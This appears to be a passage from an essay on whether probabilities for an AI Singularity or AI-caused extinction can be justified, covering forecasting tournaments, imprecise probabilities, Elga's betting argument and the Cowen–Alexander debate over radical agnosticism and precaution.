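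The acceleration that METR measured is different because AI speeding up AI research is itself part of the intelligence explosion. Measuring it helps distinguish between the two fast views, since the first predicts a larger and faster-growing acceleration. So far there is only one estimate, covering one company over about a year, and the acceleration could still fade as the problems get harder.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made forecasts that can soon be checked. They all expected that a superhuman AI researcher would probably exist at some point in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They define this as an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that by the end of 2027 AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo,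 who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

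## Whether a probability can be justified for an unprecedented event

The agnostic's fifth premise is that nobody can justify a probability for an event like a Singularity. The poor record of past forecasters doesn't prove this, because somebody else might do better. The premise is true only if no method could produce a probability that other people have good reason to accept.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for something close to this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their subject is narrower than a Singularity. They object to governments relying on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

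### Three ways to arrive at a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. One is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who are called the reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but different choices might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

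Another way to justify a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one should happen by taking the relationship between energy and frequency in thousands of small impacts and extending it to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this approach much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control at all.

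That leaves subjective estimates, which come from the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
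| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of the expert at the 75th percentile and the superforecaster at the 25th differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. At least one of these two estimates must be off from the best estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Other results from the tournament support Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the two groups gave similar answers wherever they had clear past data, such as on how much the climate will warm or how often the World Health Organization will declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, a pandemic of an engineered disease or a catastrophe caused by AI. Most participants expected human-level AI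 by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what it would do. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume such AI by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only from 0.38 to 1 percent.

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. This strict definition explains some of the low numbers, but not the gap between the groups, since both used it.

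### Measuring skill at rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether to trust a probability for a very unlikely event. The record might otherwise help when nobody can check the forecaster's method.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below some minimum, say 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. How many forecasts would it take to be 95 percent sure that F gets the better score?

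Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. F and G differ only on events with probabilities below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage is also roughly proportional to ε, so averaged over all events it is of the order of ε². Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1, and after N forecasts the average score is still uncertain by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage becomes visible only when this is well below ε², so N has to be of the order of

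1/ε⁴

If ε is 0.01, that is 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, the advantage is on the order of ε³, so the number is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion forecasts.

These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on every event above 1 percent, and most of the luck cancels out. The number of questions needed under the logarithmic score then falls to roughly 10/ε², or 100,000, of which only about 1,000 would concern events below 1 percent. A very determined organiser could collect that many. But the results would be evidence about AI extinction only if the thousand events resembled it, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious obstacle.

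Narayanan and Kapoor think another effect of the logarithmic score may inflate estimates. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for exaggerating a tiny risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 10 percent. To get the best expected score, they should report the average, about 5 percent, which is half the higher figure but about 500 times the lower one. The average may still be the right estimate. If a bridge is equally likely to be sound, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse, or badly built, with a 10 percent chance, the risk of crossing it is about 5 percent.

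They also suspect that the choice of forecasters pushes estimates up. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to think AI might change it for the worse. They think people who already worry about AI may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. They admit that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but set those reasons aside because they think people who want governments to restrict freedom must justify their numbers first. That principle is about the use of state power, so it doesn't give someone who just wants to know what to believe a reason to prefer low estimates.

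### How much of this applies to a Singularity

Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept the agnostic's fifth premise. They largely agree that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they don't object to researchers or companies doing so. But they deny that anyone has justified the existing extinction estimates well enough for governments to act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they worry that the milestones people can define precisely may not mean much. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave a 96 percent chance that machines would equal human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined equality by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

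Their argument therefore applies to some parts of a Singularity much more than to others. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research are milestone forecasts, which people can check within a few years, though many recent ones have been wrong. Forecasts of superintelligence are harder to check because there is no agreed test for it. The argument applies almost fully to forecasts of what superintelligence would do to the world, because they have neither past cases nor a good theory behind them.

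The point about measuring skill applies least to the general idea of a Singularity, because it concerns probabilities near zero and many people's estimates are well above that. Given enough similar questions, scores can easily distinguish a forecaster who says 60 percent from one who says 10.

Any estimate of the risk from AI also depends on assumptions about what people will do. One reader commented under the essay that the risk from asteroids has an obvious baseline, because asteroids come regardless of what people do. AI exists only because people develop it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two forecasters who give estimates of 1 and 10 percent may agree about the technology but disagree about how careful its developers will be. An estimate would be easier to justify if it came with a condition, such as "if companies spend no more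 on safety than they do now".

### The case for giving a number anyway

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first argues that words like "unlikely" are too imprecise. Experts might say that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, but the same is true of Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy, and the three chances are very different. A space agency might plan differently for a 5 percent chance of reaching Mars than for a 25 percent chance, and "unlikely" could mean either.

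Giving a number doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. But because she gave a number, they could see what she meant and disagree with it.

Critics often complain that giving a number like 20 percent implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of information behind it, which people can ask about separately. You should give heads 50 percent whether you know a coin is fair or know it is biased but have no idea which way.

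Alexander also points to forecasting teams such as Samotsvety. When the team gives events a 17 percent chance, about 17 percent of them happen, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. He sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event.

This is a good reason to accept the team's probabilities for impeachments and elections, where it has a track record, but it doesn't show that the team's probability for a Singularity has the same properties. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

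Giving numbers can also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose Ann puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10,000 and Ben puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. Ann gives such an attack a 1 percent chance of happening and Ben gives it 80 percent. The risk of extinction given an attack can't be greater than the overall risk divided by the chance of the attack. So if the attack happens, Ann's estimate can rise to at most 1 percent, a hundredfold increase, while Ben's can't go above 12.5 percent. Their estimates started a factor of 1,000 apart, and the attack could bring them within a factor of 13. If neither had given a number, they might not have noticed that they disagreed about cyberattacks.

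### Two base rates

A forecaster who starts from past cases has to choose which ones to count. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Cowen's essay on radical agnosticism, shows how much the estimate can depend on that choice. A forecaster could count the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everybody, and get a base rate of about 0 percent. Another could count the dozen or so times in human evolution when a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, and get about 100 percent, because the older species died out each time.

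Small samples shouldn't produce such extreme probabilities, and a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace corrects for this. If something happened s times in n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next case. The result is 1/102, or about 1 percent, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93 percent, for species. The corrected probabilities are almost as far apart as the original ones.

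Neither comparison is very close. None of the hundred inventions could make its own plans, and if one had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count it. As for the species, *Homo habilis* didn't design *Homo erectus*, and an ancestral species can disappear because its descendants change.

LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander concludes that base rates don't let anyone avoid the argument, since a person needs reasons for preferring one class to another. Cowen must give such reasons if he uses the low base rate, and so must anyone who expects disaster and uses the high one.

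The same problem arises for a Singularity in general. If the reference class is predictions that technology is about to transform human life beyond recognition, nearly all of those whose dates have passed were wrong. If the reference class is large and lasting accelerations in economic growth, there have been perhaps two in the last 10,000 years, one with farming and one with industry, which suggests a probability of about 2 percent per century. Measuring time by the amount of research done instead of in years gives a much higher figure, because most of the research in history is recent.

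Tetlock, whose forecasters often start from base rates, recommends looking at several reference classes. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. This works well when the classes yield roughly similar probabilities. If one yields 1 percent and another 93 percent, the forecast depends almost entirely on how the forecaster weights them, which is a matter of judgement.

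### Knight and Keynes

Economists have debated for a century whether all uncertainty can be measured. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or get them from statistics, as with fires among many similar houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory for a new product may have an opinion about its chances, but has no table of similar cases to check it against. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI.

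John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in 1937. He wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or how soon a new invention will be obsolete (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*).

Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. You have seen one land a hundred times, about half of them heads. You have never seen the other, and it may be biased. The evidence is equally balanced for both coins, so you might give heads 50 percent in either case, but the evidence about the first coin has much more weight.

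Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this difference can affect people's choices. In his example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because if red is more likely than blue, then "red or yellow" must be more likely than "blue or yellow". These people seem to be choosing the bets with known odds.

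A defender of single numbers can say that the weight of evidence affects how much a probability should change as you learn more. After a hundred tosses of the first coin, one more will hardly change your estimate, but a few tosses of the second could change it a lot. Similarly, if two people both give a Singularity a 30 percent probability, the one with less evidence should expect to revise it more. But this doesn't justify the choices in Ellsberg's example.

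### Dividing ignorance evenly

If you know nothing that favours one possibility over another, it seems natural to give them equal probabilities. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Alexander relies on something like it when he writes that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question with two invented words.

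If you treat every possibility as equally likely, the probability you get depends on how you divide the possibilities. Vinge's essay mentions four possible results of a Singularity, one of which is human extinction. Counting all four equally gives extinction a probability of 25 percent, but dividing the possibilities into extinction and survival gives it 50 percent. Alexander makes fun of the opposite mistake. In his example, a huge alien spaceship approaches Earth, and someone lists a hundred things the aliens might want and concludes that there is only a 1 percent chance they'll kill everyone. Adding another hundred harmless motives to the list would halve that estimate.

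This problem arises even for a quantity that has a natural scale, such as length, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of the cube factory shows. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and you know nothing else about them. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less?

- If every length up to 1 metre is equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- The area of each face is between 0 and 1 square metre, and a cube with half-metre sides has faces of 1/4 square metre. If every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4.
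- The volume is between 0 and 1 cubic metre, and a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of 1/8 cubic metre. If every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

All three questions are about the same cube, and you are equally ignorant of its length, area and volume, so the principle contradicts itself.

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* gives a more general version with any quantity X and its inverse, 1/X. Forecasts of a Singularity contain pairs like this. Suppose you know only that AI will take between one and ten years to go from human level to superintelligence. If every duration is equally likely, there is an 11 percent chance that it takes less than two years. But you could also describe the transition by its average speed, which is between a tenth of the distance and the whole distance per year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 56 percent.

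One reply is that the right way to divide the possibilities is part of what we know. If we learn that the factory's machine picks a length at random, we should spread our credence evenly over lengths. With AI, nobody knows what process plays the machine's role. Spreading credence evenly over 48 scenarios therefore shows that a probable outcome can consist of improbable versions, but not how probable a particular version is.

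Alexander's better defence of his 50 percent is that people are never totally ignorant about AI. They know, for instance, that most technologies don't destroy the world, and he thinks anyone who objects to starting at 50 percent does so because they know things like this. That is fair, but it means the probability has to come from the evidence rather than from a rule for total ignorance.

### Suspending judgement

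Perhaps an agnostic shouldn't have a probability at all. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that being agnostic about something takes more than lacking a belief either way. People in the Stone Age had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they weren't agnostic about it.

Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, one that expresses a person's indecision about what is true. An agnostic about God, for example, has a roughly neutral opinion on whether God exists. Having thought about the question isn't enough to count as suspending judgement, because someone might start to consider it, get interrupted and forget all about it. Resisting forming a belief isn't enough either. A person who is terrified of spiders may refuse to think about whether spiders have good eyesight, but only to avoid the subject.

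By this account, someone who has never heard of the Singularity isn't agnostic about it, and neither is someone who finds it too silly or frightening to consider. Friedman also allows an agnostic to lean towards one answer, so people who think a Singularity fairly likely but haven't made up their minds can still be agnostic.

*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (del Rio 2022) discusses the view that suspending judgement means having any precise credence above 0 and below 1. On that view, someone who gives a Singularity a 99 percent chance is as agnostic as someone who gives it 50 percent. Del Rio rejects one of Friedman's arguments against this view but agrees that no precise credence amounts to suspending judgement.

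Friedman's account describes the kind of attitude an agnostic has, but not how an agnostic should respond to new evidence or choose between actions. The agnostic needs something more like a probability to do either.

### A range instead of a number

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief expressed as a range or set of probabilities. Elga gives an example of when one might be appropriate. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems right, and there is no clear set of possibilities to divide the probability evenly among, but a range such as 10 to 80 percent seems reasonable.

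You can think of the range as a committee inside your head. Each member has precise probabilities that your evidence doesn't rule out, and you believe only what they all agree on. In Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, while their probabilities for blue run from 0 to 2/3. You can read Nielsen's limits for the probability of a Singularity, 0.2 percent and just over 70 percent, the same way. A range can also include both answers to the question about the speed of AI, 11 and 56 percent, without contradiction.

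When new evidence arrives, you update each probability in the range by Bayes' rule. Suppose your range for a Singularity is 1 to 99 percent, and you see something ten times as likely if one is coming as if one is not. The lowest probability rises from 1 to 9 percent and the highest from 99 to 99.9. A second observation of the same strength raises the lowest to 50 percent.

If somebody who knows nothing about the Singularity gives it the widest possible range of probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent, no evidence can change that range. A probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent stays where it is, and the probabilities in between move but still fill the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem "belief inertia". Someone with this range is in the same position as a person who thinks the Singularity is unknowable in principle, because no evidence could make any difference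 to them. An ordinary agnostic, who wants to be able to learn, has to rule out some of the extreme probabilities from the start.

### Elga's bets

Elga thinks ranges of probabilities are natural but irrational, and argues from two bets. Let H be some statement, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The first bet loses you $10 if H is true and wins you $15 if it is false. The second, offered immediately afterwards, wins you $15 if H is true and loses you $10 if it is false. You know in advance that you will be offered both. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not H is true, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

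If you have a single probability for H, you will never refuse both bets. The first is worth taking on its own if the probability is below 60 percent, and the second if it is above 40 percent, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

Now suppose your range is 10 to 80 percent. On average, the first bet gains $12.50 at 10 percent and loses $5 at 80 percent. The second loses $7.50 at 10 percent and gains $10 at 80 percent. Members of your committee disagree about each bet, so it seems that you may refuse either of them. But then you may refuse both, and miss the $5 you would be certain to gain by taking both.

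Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent. But if the evidence is too vague to justify a precise probability, it is hard to see how it could justify precise betting odds. You could also adopt a rule against refusing the second bet after refusing the first. Elga objects that if you care only about money, the second bet offers you the same prospects whether or not you refused the first, so your past refusal shouldn't matter.

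Chandler replies that you can avoid the problem with a well-known cautious rule, judging each option by its lowest expected payoff across your range. Suppose you know that you will follow the rule both times and that your range won't change. If you refuse the first bet, you will also refuse the second, because its lowest expected payoff is −$7.50, and you will end up with nothing. If you take the first bet, you will also take the second, because the two together guarantee $5, while the first alone has a lowest expected payoff of −$5. You can foresee this when you are offered the first bet, so you take both.

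Chandler also proves that some more permissive rules still allow people to refuse both bets, so Elga's example counts against those rules. The cautious rule has drawbacks too, since it can lead people to turn down free information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply differently, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Elga admits having no further argument to offer someone who thinks refusing both bets can be rational. His example is therefore a good reason to be careful when acting on a range of probabilities, but it doesn't show that everyone must have a single probability for a Singularity.

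Ranges also help with the conflict between the agnostic's second and fifth premises, which is that someone who can't justify any probability can't justify calling a detailed scenario improbable. Suppose a scenario has ten parts, and the agnostic thinks the probability of each, given the earlier ones, is between 50 and 90 percent. The probability of the whole scenario is then between 0.1 and 35 percent. That whole range is below 50 percent, so the agnostic can call the scenario improbable without choosing a single probability.

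The ends of the range need some justification too, and Narayanan and Kapoor could ask why the upper limit is 90 percent instead of 95. But the agnostic doesn't need an exact limit, because the whole scenario stays below 50 percent as long as its ten conditional probabilities average no more than 93 percent. To argue this way, the agnostic has to give up the claim that nobody can justify any probability and say instead that nobody can justify a precise one.

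## What follows for action from not knowing

Governments and companies have to decide how fast to develop AI and how much to spend on preparing for it, whether or not anyone can give a precise probability for a Singularity. Tyler Cowen thinks agnostics should favour going ahead. Others think the same uncertainty is a reason to be careful.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen published his essay in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He begins with two things most living Americans have always been able to take for granted: their country's dominance, which has kept them fairly safe, and the absence of radical technological change. He thinks AI is about to bring radical change back, and that American dominance may not last either, depending on what happens in Ukraine and Taiwan. Hardly anyone is used to living through this kind of history. He regards nearly all the reactions to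 AI he has seen, from both optimists and pessimists, as ways of coping.

Cowen's main comparison is with the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and played a part in Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea that all this would follow. Nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels or fire either, and a cautious person could have objected that fire would burn everything. Cowen thinks people were right to go ahead with the printing press and fire. He concludes that people can make imperfect short-term forecasts about such technologies, but that nobody is good at predicting their medium-term or long-term results.

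These examples show that a technology can turn out well even if nobody foresees its effects, but not that the next one probably will. In his reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also pointed out that the printing press changed things gradually. Most Europeans could have lived their lives between its invention around 1440 and the Reformation in 1517 without noticing much difference. People had decades to adjust, and they might not have that long in a Singularity.

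When somebody predicts that AI is likely to destroy humanity, Cowen recommends responding with "radical agnosticism", on which all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely", rather than disputing the argument on its own terms. He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine. It distresses him to read about people who have argued themselves into treating extinction as a major concern, because he thinks long argument gives them "an illusion of predictability". He thinks it also makes them gloomier, because destroying things is easier than creating them, and describing how everything ends is much easier than explaining how a transformed society would work.

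This suspicion is reasonable and fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that a story can make an outcome seem more likely. But optimists can fall for stories too. A long essay about AI curing diseases and ending poverty may give a reader the same false sense of having seen the future. And even if long arguments tend to make people gloomy, we still wouldn't know which step of a particular argument is wrong. Mowshowitz added that he almost never hears worried people rely on the ease of destruction. They usually argue that something much more intelligent than people would get its way.

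Cowen supports alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He treats it like work on improving any other technology.

Cowen then considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land safely. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the calm decades are ending with or without AI. Since people will face radical uncertainty anyway, they should ask whether they will at least get something in return. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because AI offers immense benefits, help with other dangers to humanity and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. If America waited, China might get there first, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement when countries haven't even been able to revive the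 World Trade Organization.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is concluding that "it'll be fine" because the situation is completely uncertain.

Alexander argues against this with the example of an alien starship. If astronomers saw a ship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could say what would happen next, but nobody would find that reassuring. He looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and couldn't find one that worked. Appealing to the low base rate of inventions that kill everyone fails because other base rates support the opposite conclusion. Counting the aliens' possible motives fails because "the aliens want to study us" covers far more futures than a story in which their religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic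 years.

Cowen might also mean that people should treat a danger as negligible until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus in Wuhan, when doctors found no studies on whether it could spread from person to person and told the public there was no evidence it could. There was no evidence against it either, and the virus did spread between people.

Alexander also complains that "distant possibility" could mean almost anything. It might mean 1 percent or 33 percent, which was his own estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction.

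Mowshowitz mainly disagreed about what counts as a specific scenario. When humans first mastered fire, someone could have predicted that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need. That prediction would have been right, even though it left out the steam engine and nearly everything else. Mowshowitz thinks his own prediction is about as general. He expects that if people create something more intelligent than themselves that thinks faster, can copy itself and has goals, it will end up in control of the future. He finds some detailed stories of how this could happen quite likely, but his worry doesn't depend on any of them.

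He goes too far when he treats agnosticism itself as a reason for alarm. He writes that most possible arrangements of matter contain little that people value, so someone who had no idea what AI would do should expect a bad result. This again judges likelihood by counting scenarios, the same mistake as concluding that the starship is safe because we can list many harmless motives. A superintelligence wouldn't choose an arrangement of matter at random, and its makers would have at least some influence on what it wanted.

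### Whether Cowen commits it

Cowen's case for going ahead with AI depends mostly on his claim that stasis is over. If every available option is radically uncertain, uncertainty alone can't be a reason to reject one of them. Alexander barely addresses this argument. Cowen also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, but he never writes that AI will be fine because nobody can foresee what it will do.

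However, Cowen commits the fallacy, or something very close to it, when he discusses extinction. He treats extinction as one distant possibility among many and writes that this "should not impress you very much". But many different futures end in extinction, so it can be fairly likely even if each of those futures is unlikely.

The argument about stasis shows that people can't keep the world of 2022, but not that they have to develop AI as fast as possible, since there are many speeds in between. Mowshowitz answered the question about the plane by saying that if everyone on Earth had to fly eventually, he would first work on making planes safer.

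Cowen's argument also depends on forecasts that AI will do more good than harm, that China would build similar systems if America waited, and that no treaty is possible. If nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, he can't be confident that this one will do more good than harm. He may be right about China, but that would make waiting less useful without making AI any safer. Mowshowitz illustrates this with numbers he doesn't endorse: a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly, and a 75 percent chance if America leaves it to China. It may then be right for America to go ahead, but "with heavy hearts", and nobody should pretend that the 50 percent is close to zero just because it is hard to define.

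### Cowen's own forecasts

Cowen has made long-range forecasts about AI himself. In *The economic impact of AI* (2023), five months after the essay, he guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to America's annual growth rate. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he put it at half a point. According to a summary of his May 2026 talk, reproduced in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expected growth to rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

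Cowen was optimistic about AI itself in 2025, and his reasons mostly concerned the rest of the economy. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast regulators approved them. Slow and inefficient parts of the economy, many of them run or subsidised by the government, tend to become a larger share of it over time. In some kinds of work, the weakest member of a team sets the pace, and soon the weakest members will be human. Electricity took up to forty years to spread. Growth in North America has stayed close to 2 percent a year through wars, depressions and four centuries of new technology. Cowen can't fully explain this, and he advises anyone else who can't to be wary of forecasts far from 2 percent.

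Agnostics can make guesses, and Cowen calls his estimate "very much a guess". His advice to stay close to 2 percent resembles a forecast of no change, which is hard to beat for slow-moving quantities. But AI adding half a point to growth for decades is also a specific scenario, and by the standard of his 2023 essay it should be pretty unlikely. It also implies less change than Cowen suggests when he writes that the world would be "very different a few decades out". After 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5 percent would be only about 16 percent larger than one growing at 2 percent.

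The 2025 post is also the kind of argument he had warned against. In 2023 he mocked worriers for their "nine-part argument", and his own case for a slow take-off has nine numbered parts. The post is better reasoned than the essay because people can check and dispute its reasons. But if reasoning about bottlenecks can justify forecasting slow change, reasoning about self-improving AI could in principle justify forecasting fast change. People would then have to compare the arguments, which radical agnosticism was supposed to make unnecessary.

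Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, even though economists can't foresee most of them today. This can be a good inference, just as you can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves. But people who expect enormous harm reason the same way, and if being unable to name the harms in advance counts against them, the same objection applies to his prediction of benefits.

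Cowen also wrote in 2025 that market prices didn't reflect an expectation of very rapid transformation, and he has since challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that such people have mostly advised him to buy. Their advice to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, paid off well. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and might then kill everyone, but only the first belief matters much to an investor, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Prices are therefore better evidence of whether investors expect fast growth than of whether that growth would be safe.

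### Agnosticism as a reason for caution

The essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* starts from "deep agnosticism" about where the danger from AI might come from, and recommends preparing for surprises. Its first premise is that AI will probably change every aspect of life more, in a short time, than anything has since our species appeared. Its second is that people can't steer such rapid change precisely, especially when the technology is new and the nations, companies and AIs involved want different things. It follows that the change might turn out very badly for humans.

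The essay gives no probability of extinction and calls debates about the exact number "distracting at best". Someone who accepts the argument should want governments, AI companies and public debate to be good at responding to events that nobody predicted. They should also want people to understand the technology as deeply as possible, as well as peace, the rule of law and some way for AIs to make mutually beneficial deals with humans. More speculatively, humanity might need the help of many AIs wiser than people are now.

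Agnostics don't have to accept the first premise, which is a bold forecast. Cowen's growth figures imply that it is false. The conclusion is only that a very bad result is possible, which is true of many things. That may be enough to justify cheap precautions, but not expensive ones.

### A decision table

How likely a fast transition has to be before preparing for it makes sense depends on what is at stake. Suppose a government can prepare at a cost of 5, in any unit you like. A fast transition would do damage of 100 if the government hasn't prepared and 20 if it has. The total costs are:

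| | No fast transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| Don't prepare | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 5 + 20 = 25 |

If p is the probability of a fast transition, the expected cost is 100p without preparation and 5 + 20p with it. Preparing is cheaper on average when

100p > 5 + 20p, so p > 5/80 = 6.25 percent

An agnostic can use this result without choosing a precise probability. Someone whose range runs from 10 to 70 percent should prepare, because every probability in it is above the 6.25 percent threshold. Someone whose range starts at 0.2 percent, as Nielsen's does, gets no clear answer from expected costs, because the range includes probabilities both below and above that threshold.

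Another method uses no probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from your choice and the loss from the best choice, given what happened. If you don't prepare and the transition comes, your regret is 100 − 25 = 75. If you prepare and it doesn't come, your regret is 5. A person who wants to minimize their greatest possible regret will therefore prepare.

With two options and two outcomes, this rule always leads to the same choice as assuming that each outcome has a 50 percent chance. It therefore brings back the principle of indifference and its problems, although it sounds ideal for someone who thinks that nobody can justify a probability. Following it would also mean preparing for any made-up disaster that was terrible enough and easy enough to prepare for.

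### When preparation is costly

A cost of 5 might represent safety research, emergency planning or a better-staffed government agency. Limits on AI development could cost much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts both that cost and the need for limits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. But in 2026 he became convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He expects progress would still seem fast.

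Suppose that limits on AI development cost 50 and reduce the damage by the same amount as before, from 100 to 20. They are worth it only if the probability of a fast transition is above 50/80, or 62.5 percent. Minimizing the greatest possible regret now favors having no limits, because that regret is 50 with limits, if no transition comes, and 30 without them, if one does. Someone who should clearly pay for emergency planning may therefore have good reason to oppose limits on AI development.

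The answer changes again if the stakes are higher. If an uncontrolled transition would do damage of 1,000, and limits would reduce this to 200, then limits that cause a loss of 50 are worth imposing at any probability above 6.25 percent. So two people who agree about the probability may still disagree about limits because one thinks of a bad transition as a severe recession and the other as extinction.

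It also matters how well limits work. If other countries carry on, limits in one country might reduce the damage only from 100 to 80. Limits that sacrifice 50 to prevent 20 in damage do more harm than good, even if the transition is certain. Cowen's point about China is a claim about how much limits would achieve.

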